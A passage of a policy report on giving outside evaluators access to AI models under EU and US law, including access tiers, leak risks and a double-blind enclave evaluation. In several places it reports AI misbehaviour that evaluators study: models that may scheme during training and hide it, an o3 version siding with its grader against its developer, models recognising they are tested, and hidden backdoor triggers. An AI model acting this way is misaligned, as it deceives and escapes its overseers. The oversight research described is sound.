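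The law has not corrected the imbalance much so far. It moved the decision on access to internal data from the company to a regulator, but regulators then asked for a level of preparation that favours the best-equipped critics. Some of that caution was reasonable for a new procedure involving personal data. If regulators approve and publish a few applications, later applicants could copy the parts that worked, which would make applying easier.

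It is also not yet clear whether findings from internal data lead to action. Article 40 does not oblige platforms or regulators to respond to what researchers publish, and AlgorithmWatch says it needs more confidence that enforcement will follow. In September 2025, it searched for information about the German government, and several AI Overviews named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. It joined other groups in a complaint to the German regulator and soon afterwards found such summaries harder to trigger, but it does not know whether the complaint caused the change. It had gathered this evidence from the public search page, without special access.

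On 4 December 2026, the Commission opened a six-week consultation on the whole act. Scott reports that the review will consider what role outside groups should play in enforcement, which gives researchers a chance to ask for a duty to respond.

### Privacy, trade secrets and burden

While the Commission was drafting the rules, platforms objected that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. The platforms wanted researchers held accountable for any misuse. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell data.

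This is a good answer for public posts but a weaker one for private records, which an advertiser would not normally receive either. Platforms can also point to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a Cambridge University psychologist collected the data of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app and passed them to a political consultancy. The vetting procedure is largely meant to prevent a repeat. The regulator can match the conditions of access to the sensitivity of the data, for example by requiring researchers to work on the company's or a third party's secure system and take away only their results. AI researchers have proposed much the same arrangement for model weights.

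The strength of the platforms' trade-secrets objection depends on what researchers request. Researchers asked for records of experiments in which platforms try a new feature on some users and compare them with the rest. These records would be excellent evidence of how a design affects people, but they would also be useful to competitors. Requiring researchers to be free of commercial interests reduces that risk. A platform that still objects must offer an alternative, and the regulator weighs the objection and the alternative. Because no application has been approved, nobody knows how strictly regulators will interpret the trade-secrets ground, and an interpretation lenient towards platforms could make the right of access much less useful.

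The figures so far give little support to the complaint about burden. Forty-nine applications in almost seven months average roughly two for each of the about 25 services, although social media companies received more than their share. The European Commission's delegated act also lets companies base their catalogues on documents they already have for advertisers and app developers. Demand could rise sharply after the first approvals, and the burden would then be worth reassessing.

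American politicians have also objected that the act is a tool of censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes how Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the decision against X in January 2026 and presented it as a secret censorship ruling. The act's rules on researcher access require X to let people study posts that are already public and do not require it to remove any.

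### What carries over to AI models

Article 40 will soon apply to an AI company directly. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many conversations never involve a web search, and that it is unclear whether the law covers those conversations. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

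If regulators agree, vetted researchers could request records of real conversations, which outsiders lacked in the dispute over ChatGPT Health. For example, a researcher studying public health risks in Europe could request a sample with names removed. The right to access public data would be much less useful, because most ChatGPT answers are visible only to the person who asked.

Several features of the procedure would suit a law on AI models. A regulator chooses the researchers. The company may object only on a few grounds and must suggest an alternative if it does. Researchers must publish. None of the agreements between developers and embedded evaluators gives outsiders all of this.

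Other features would need to change. Article 40 gives researchers records of what a system has done, but evaluators usually want to run new tests, which a right to data does not include. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on access to the models.

The timetable is also too slow for AI. METR reported on the Hugging Face breach within a month. After 175 working days, a developer may have replaced the model and could tell researchers that they had studied an old version. A law for AI would need to require developers to keep old versions available and to make access decisions faster, perhaps by having the regulator approve a list of evaluators in advance.

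The threshold of 45 million users makes sense for a social network, whose effects on society grow with its audience, but it is a poor guide to the dangers of an AI model. The main model in the Hugging Face breach had no public users.

Security would also be a harder problem, because weights can leak and a developer could plausibly object on security grounds to almost any request for white-box access. The regulator would need a secure facility and staff who could judge whether an objection was genuine.

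Analyzing the data also costs money. OpenAI gave METR free credits for its analysis of the breach, but a university group that obtained similar records under Article 40 would have to find its own funding.

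## Access to models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems and the models behind them, goes further than the Digital Services Act because it allows the model itself to be tested. Under Article 92, the European Commission can order a company to provide access to a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) and can appoint independent experts to examine it. Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice that commits them to giving outside evaluators access. A critic has no right to start either process, because the Commission chooses its experts and the companies choose their evaluators.

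### What the Commission can order

The European Commission can evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the act, if documents are not enough to establish this. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. According to AI Tech Connect, these enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

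The act itself describes access vaguely, as access through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission gives the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, for access to the computers that run it, for the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a conversation, and for all the access the developer's employees have.

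This would cover most of what evaluators say they lack. An expert who can change a model's state could repeat the experiments in which researchers edited o3's reasoning or suppressed Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, and the developer must remove any limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. The outside testers who complained in July about shared connections and usage caps had no right to such terms.

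The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supports this because a developer that watched the tests could adjust the model's behaviour to suit them. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI.

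The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission might therefore have had trouble using its Article 92 power to examine the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

### Whom the Commission can appoint

The Commission can choose evaluators by inviting experts to apply, picking from a standing list it keeps, or directly appointing members of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. A university group or a small non-profit could apply, but before appointing it, the Commission must assess whether it can keep confidential material secure.

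The Commission judges an expert's independence by considering whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and any contracts they have had with one over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Uuk points out that the EU's medicines agency bars experts who have worked for the industry in the past three years, and that its food safety agency asks experts to declare five years of interests. Uuk also thought the draft missed research funding, free computing access and advisory board seats. But in the same comments, Uuk proposes letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because so few others have the skills.

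The final regulation adopted some of this advice. Experts must declare their interests, a requirement Uuk had found missing from the draft. The Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise about an expert's independence. A developer can object to an expert, but the objection justifies dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the act's criteria. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators that received access this autumn.

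The rules are weakest on publication. Uuk asked for a duty to publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed, but the final regulation doesn't include one. The experts must also keep sensitive information confidential. Under Article 92, an expert could see the weights and source code, yet the public might never learn the result. METR could tell the public what it found after the breach, although it had much narrower access to OpenAI's records.

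The regulation doesn't set how long an evaluation should last. The Commission decides that case by case, so it can allow more time for a difficult model, but experts have no guaranteed minimum.

### Who can make the Commission listen

The scientific panel is one of two groups outside the Commission with a formal way to raise a concern about a general-purpose model. Under Article 90, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the act's stricter rules. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to.

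Under Article 89, downstream providers (businesses or other bodies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model) can complain that a developer has broken the act. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must let the complainant give its views before dropping the case.

A start-up that built a triage tool on one of OpenAI's models could therefore complain about that model, but the Mount Sinai researchers who tested ChatGPT Health could not, nor could a patient who followed its advice. Anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach of the act, but those authorities do not supervise general-purpose models. Critics can write to the Commission or try to interest a member of the panel, but both are free to ignore them.

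The risk of retaliation also makes the right to complain less useful. Uuk notes that a downstream provider often depends on the developer it would be complaining about, which could raise its prices or worsen or cut off its access. Uuk proposed treating a complainant's identity as confidential by default. The final regulation protects business secrets and "other confidential information", but does not mention complainants' identities.

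The developer's position is much stronger. Before the Commission can fine it, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and its response can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's file without redactions. These are reasonable protections for a company facing a large fine. Uuk objects that researchers and civil society groups have no formal way to submit evidence in the same proceedings, although interested third parties can do so in EU competition cases.

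### What the Code of Practice promises

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on outside evaluators.

Signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must let outsiders test the model version with the fewest safeguards after release and read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). They add that evaluation teams must also get, where appropriate, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions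 to the model), the training data and the results of earlier tests.

The Code also says that access for monitoring after release should be free, and that signatories will not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith. This resembles the safe harbour that researchers have asked for, but it covers only evaluators whom the company has accepted, so it does little for a researcher with an ordinary account. Evaluators must be qualified, and a company may release a model without outside evaluation if it has searched for evaluators and found nobody suitable.

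How much access a company must give evaluators depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code leaves open to interpretation. A company may meet this standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each of the three.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
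| Access to the model | Black-box, with versions from during training, a version that does not refuse, the full chain of thought, and filters that can be switched off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the responses of safety filters | Adds activations, gradients, custom training methods and the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, a list of safeguards and how well they work | Adds detailed evaluation methods and settings | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and safety datasets |
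| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Most outsiders get less than Level 1 access. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could offer Level 2 now, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others have given some outsiders parts of it. In January 2026 they knew of no developer that had allowed outsiders more than 20 business days, and they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

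The different kinds of access are treated as options to choose from, because one can sometimes make up for another. Word probabilities, for example, save time by reducing the number of runs needed. Extra documents are of little use to a team with only a week to read them. But some faults, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, are very hard to find from the model's outputs, even when evaluators also have all of the training data.

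The proposal has two weaknesses. First, the access level depends on whether a new model is judged a minor update or a step change, and the developer knows most about the model at that stage. A developer that underestimates its model would grant Level 1 access, and evaluators might then miss the evidence that the developer should have granted Level 3. Second, the standards depend on current practice. If "best practice" means what developers usually allow, developers can keep the standard low by all granting little access. The Commission could avoid both problems by setting the access level itself for the most capable models.

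Apollo Research wants access to cover the training process as well as the finished model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes Apollo's argument that a model might start to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it before release, when most testing takes place. Apollo proposes that outsiders test intermediate versions, examine the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. In one Apollo test of o3 versions, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

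Apollo, which would like to carry out these assessments itself, argues that they would not delay a release because they could run alongside training. Level 1 already includes model versions from partway through training, but none of the three levels includes a review of the developer's decisions.

### What could leak

Developers mainly object that every increase in access gives someone a new way to steal a model, learn how it was made or misuse it. Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tried to identify which kinds of access create which risks. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. Google supported the project.

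The resulting matrix rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. A "high" rating means the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings do not estimate how likely an attack is. The table below shows five of the eight risks, with a dash where the matrix has no rating.

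| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Copying how it was made | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Weights and activations, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Weights and safety controls, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| System prompts and settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
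| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Connected tools and filters | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

The other three risks are use of the model to cause harm, stolen passwords or keys, and access that continues after it should have ended. Hurel and colleagues rated 13 of the 47 combinations as high. Four of the 13 come from the ability to change the model, which they consider the riskiest kind of access overall.

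The matrix is evidence against treating black-box access as safe and white-box access as dangerous. It gives querying a high risk rating for bypassing safeguards, and someone who submits enough queries can train a copy of the model on the answers. Paying customers can already do both, so giving an evaluator the same access to a model already on sale adds little risk. The added risk is larger when the developer supplies an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

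Documents can be as sensitive as the model. Training data is rated high-risk because others could use it to copy how a model was made, and test results are rated high-risk for accidental leaks because they can list known weaknesses. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers still faces risk if it emails an evaluator a full safety report.

Hurel and colleagues illustrate each risk with a real case, but few involve evaluators. A former Google employee allegedly stole secrets about the company's computing systems. OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have copied its models by querying them on a large scale. A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to anyone. The closest case to a leak by an evaluator is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the full weights of its LLaMA model, which then ended up on a file-sharing network. Evaluators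 rarely need their own copy of a model's weights.

These examples show that the losses are possible, but not that evaluators cause many of them. Companies rarely disclose such incidents, so the number is unknown. A sensible rule would let developers insist on precautions that match the access, but not let them refuse access merely because a leak is possible.

The suggested precautions include keys that expire automatically, checks on evaluators' staff, secure rooms and software that prevents anyone from exporting the weights. Hurel and colleagues also want sessions logged and patterns of questions reviewed, which would help to catch a thief. But a developer that reads the logs learns what the evaluator is testing, and the Commission gave itself the power to switch logging off for exactly that reason. (The matrix does not cover testing by government regulators.)

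### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also need confidentiality, because private test questions lose value once a developer has seen them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the problem of "mutual privacy" and says that a good arrangement has to protect the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's test from the developer.

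Under ordinary arrangements, either the developer receives the test questions or the evaluator receives the weights, which protects one side at the other's expense. A contract can forbid misuse, but neither side can easily check that the other has complied, and questions can slip into training data by accident. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite work by Xu and colleagues that they say found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. They knew of no outside evaluator that had ever received a leading developer's weights to keep a test secret.

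Secure hardware might protect both sides. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells such technology, describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels organisation. It would let evaluators record and alter a model's activations and calculate some gradients on a protected machine, while software controlled what data left the machine.

In August 2026, Google and AVERI announced a test that used protected hardware to keep each side's secrets from the other. AVERI evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions that Google could not read.

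### How the double-blind test worked

The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its working memory. The owner of the machine can switch it off, but in principle cannot see what it is doing. Each side needs proof that the enclave is genuine and is running the agreed software before it sends anything secret. That proof is called attestation, and Trask and colleagues explain how it should work:

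1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to create a private signing key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that lets anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. As the machine starts up, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before running it. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint, since even a small change to the software produces a different one.
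3. The chip signs a report that contains these hashes.
4. Each party asks for the report and supplies a new random number that must appear in it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
5. Each party compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If they all match, it sends its material to the enclave through an encrypted connection.

A hash is useful only if the parties know which software it belongs to. Ideally, the source code is public, and anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hash. An outsider could then detect a substitute that secretly copied the questions.

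In an evaluation, each side also has code it wants to hide. Google doesn't want to reveal how it runs its models, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it scores the answers. The proposed solution would let each side black out parts of its code, while a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The enclave runs code only after both sides approve it, and the program's check would let AVERI approve code it had not fully read.

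For the test, Google loaded the model's weights into an enclave on its own cloud service, with a single NVIDIA H100 processor. AVERI supplied held-back questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation of the same model, with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

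| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Could see | Could not see | Could not see |
| AVERI's questions | Could not see | Could see | Could not see |
| The model's answers | Could not see | Could see | Could not see |
| Google's code for running the model | Could see | Could see in part | Could not see |
| AVERI's findings | Received a confidential report | Wrote the report | Received no score |

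*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) confirms on Google's behalf that the company could not see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the answers either. OpenMined is the non-profit that wrote the software for submitting and approving each side's material. In 2024 it tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's institute, but used an old public model and five rows of public data, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

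MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google its findings in confidence, with some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free credits from several, including Google DeepMind. The parties published the method and its weaknesses but no safety score, so readers learned that the arrangement worked but not how safe the model is.

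### How much of the objection it answers

The test addresses the fear of theft well, because AVERI examined a commercial model without ever holding a copy of it. A thief who broke into AVERI's systems would not have found the weights. Developers can no longer argue that an evaluator must either reveal its questions or take a copy of the model.

AVERI's secrets had weaker protection because AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Trask and colleagues disclose that Google could not run the model on open-source components alone without a great deal of engineering, so some of its code was neither inspected nor automatically checked, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also cannot build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses a private key. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

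An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so the party with the most reason to look at the questions ran the machine and helped to certify it. Nothing suggests that Google looked, but an evaluator that distrusted Google would want another company's cloud and an independent check of the attestation. An outside review of the set-up would also be useful, because half of the 30 people who signed the technical report had a Google affiliation and the rest came from the other organisations involved.

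Attestation shows which software is running, but Google chose which weights to load. A developer could submit an unusually well-behaved version of its model, so an evaluator worried about cheating would need another check, such as comparing a hash of the loaded weights with a hash of those used in the public service.

The test also did nothing to stop an evaluator from misusing the model. AVERI could read every answer, and misuse may have been harder to catch because Google could not see what AVERI asked. The risk is minor for a small model already on sale, but a dishonest evaluator could use a powerful model stripped of its safeguards to collect instructions for an attack without the developer noticing. The enclave could release only total scores, but evaluators often need to read individual answers to understand a failure. Alternatively, a third party, such as a government institute, could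 hold the logs and open them only if there were grounds for suspicion.

The processor's 80 gigabytes of memory also limit the size of the model it can hold. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors for its weights alone, all exchanging encrypted data. Trask and colleagues name this multi-processor setup as their next step. They put the slowdown from encryption at under 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's own account of its hardware.

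They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. This is a problem for evaluators with fewer resources, because AVERI had help from engineers at Google and OpenMined, and a university group would have to persuade a developer to go to the same trouble. This work should take less effort if the parties can reuse standard contracts and software. Trask and colleagues hope that checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser.

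AVERI's test was also black-box, with less access than Level 1 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. An enclave could support deeper work, as Pour Demain proposes, but an evaluator who wants internal test reports or training records would still need the developer to provide them. An enclave also does not prevent people from repeating what they have read.

Developers can therefore no longer cite the risk of theft as a general reason to refuse outside tests of small models. The objection still has some force for the largest models and for versions without safeguards. The Commission could help narrow it further, because Article 92 lets it specify the technical means of access. When the Commission orders a developer to switch off logging, it must trust the developer to comply. If it required an enclave on a third party's cloud, its experts could check that logging was off before sending their first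 question.

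## Audit laws in Illinois and California, and the constitutional challenge to disclosure

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission chooses the experts who examine a model. American legislators have so far left that choice to the developer. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California will designate and register auditors without requiring anyone to hire one.

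### What Illinois requires

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The harm counts only if the model does one of a few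 listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Bad medical advice is not on the list, so the audit would not cover the failures that the Mount Sinai group found in ChatGPT Health.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met the law's related duties, such as publishing a report with each new model. If a developer commits in its framework to testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, the auditor would check that the developer ran the tests and acted on the results. The law lists ten topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

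The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The law does not mention running the model, inspecting its weights or supplying compute. An auditor could argue that it cannot check some claims without testing the model, but the developer could reply that "materials" means documents. The developer may also require the auditor to read the materials only on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. METR's check for missing transcripts at OpenAI would have been hard without notes.

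The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results. It is unclear whether free credits, such as those METR accepted from OpenAI, count as a financial interest. If they do, an auditor that relied on them would have to find another source of compute.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact, and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The auditor has no stated right to tell the public whether the redactions change the overall impression the report gives, a right METR secured in its agreement with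 Anthropic.

The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy too. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The law exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the best evidence might be in the redacted passages.

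For most violations, including failure to have an audit, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. Large developers must also file a yearly statement of who owns them and whom to contact. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or to correct false information in it. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but officials are required to review only the reports that developers send.

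### What California requires

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent verification organisations. By January 2028, a state agency must publish the criteria, which include technical expertise, methods for assessing risk and controls on conflicts of interest.

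Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire an IVO to build or operate an AI system. IVOs have no right of access, so they see only what a client agrees to show them. The client may pay market rates but cannot tie payment to the result. An IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance, but does not have to report its findings.

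A developer might still want an assessment to reassure customers or help it in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Two earlier versions of the bill offered developers of certified models more protection. The first gave them a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and the second created a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped both provisions, which reduced the incentive to hire an IVO but also the benefit of finding a lenient one.

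They also dropped a plan for a state commission on AI standards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety. Under the final law, the agency draws on standards and best practices that others have published.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit from January 2029 without registering. Auditors may not assess their own work, or assign to an audit anyone who worked on its subject for the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final version bars them only while they are taking part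 in it.

The auditor gives the company a report, which must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Critics would find that section very useful but may never see it, because the law does not require anyone to publish the report.

Registration could worry researchers who work without a developer's permission. The law probably doesn't affect a university group that tests a public chatbot, because the group studies the model's answers, not the company's internal controls. It is more likely to apply to a charity that obtains leaked records and checks them against state law.

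Omidyar Network (2026), an organisation that makes grants and investments, supported both bills, calling them a "thoughtful and durable framework". The bills give the public a way to check an auditor's credentials and report misconduct. Connecticut is trying something similar on a smaller scale, with a pilot programme of up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs).

### The federal bill

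Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a stronger national system in the FRONTIER Act, also called the FRONTIER AI Act. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee after its introduction on 23 July 2026 and was still pending there in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the FRONTIER Act as introduced but not enacted.

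The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's two main tiers. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO for continuing assessment. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

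The licensing rules would also give IVOs a reason to be strict. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO might respond by recommending every precaution it could think of, but that seems less harmful than approving whatever a client proposes.

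The bill would define protection as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That requires a value judgement as well as a measurement. Two competent IVOs could agree on a model's chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh that risk. Kalkar and colleagues would rather have IVOs supply evidence and leave such decisions to regulators and courts.

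Congress would also prevent states from requiring their own catastrophic-risk audits of developers, and the summary names the Illinois law as one of the targets. A state attorney general could still opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft from the same two representatives in which the limit on state laws would have lasted three years.

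| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an assessor? | Yes, every year, if it is large | No | Yes, an annual auditor, plus an IVO if it is very large |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, from licensed organisations in the case of IVOs |
| What can the assessor see? | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever the developer agrees to show | For IVOs, unredacted records at any time |
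| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing about the findings | A redacted audit report |

### A paid professional or an unwelcome critic

Only professionals hired by the developer gain access under these laws. A university or charity can qualify, and SB 813 expressly includes both as possible auditors, but a developer would still have to choose them. A developer that can hire a consulting firm has little reason to choose a group that has criticised it.

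Under the Illinois law, the published audit report must name the people involved and explain their methods, their conflicts of interest and any significant departure from the law's requirements, subject to redaction. This helps critics question a developer, since a journalist could compare the report with the company's public statements, but it doesn't help them test the developer's model.

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objects for a different reason. In debates over AI accountability, it has argued that compulsory outside audits are premature because auditors lack settled standards, and it has preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems. The laws partly reflect this lack of standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", though few exist for the safety of advanced AI, and California's AB 1405 requires recognised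 standards only where suitable ones are available.

The objection is weaker against an audit of whether a company followed its own plan, because an auditor doesn't need an international standard to check that the company ran a test it had promised. Judging whether the test was any good is much harder. Kalkar and colleagues suggest introducing requirements gradually as methods improve, and letting an IVO report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A developer then couldn't pass by withholding information.

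The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) wants more outside scrutiny but doubts that current evaluators are independent enough. Kalkar and colleagues quote its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), in which Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva describe "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. Many people in both groups belong to the same professional and social circles and share similar ideas about which AI risks matter. This could create a "monoculture" that overlooks other kinds of harm.

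Rules about shareholdings and fees do not address this, since two people can share a blind spot without having financial ties. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to include specialists in the field where the system is used, and sometimes members of the affected community. That would help if those people could influence the choice of questions. Admitting some critics whom the developer did not choose would address CDT's concern more directly, but none of the three measures provides for this.

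### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditor

Illinois and California forbid paying auditors based on the result of the audit. But an auditor on a fixed fee can still be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings of their own securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

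The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in India. In Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly environmental audit and send the report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

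They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the usual system. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, a practice known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

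The usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors missed or concealed almost nine in ten violations. Many of their readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they were choosing numbers that would pass.

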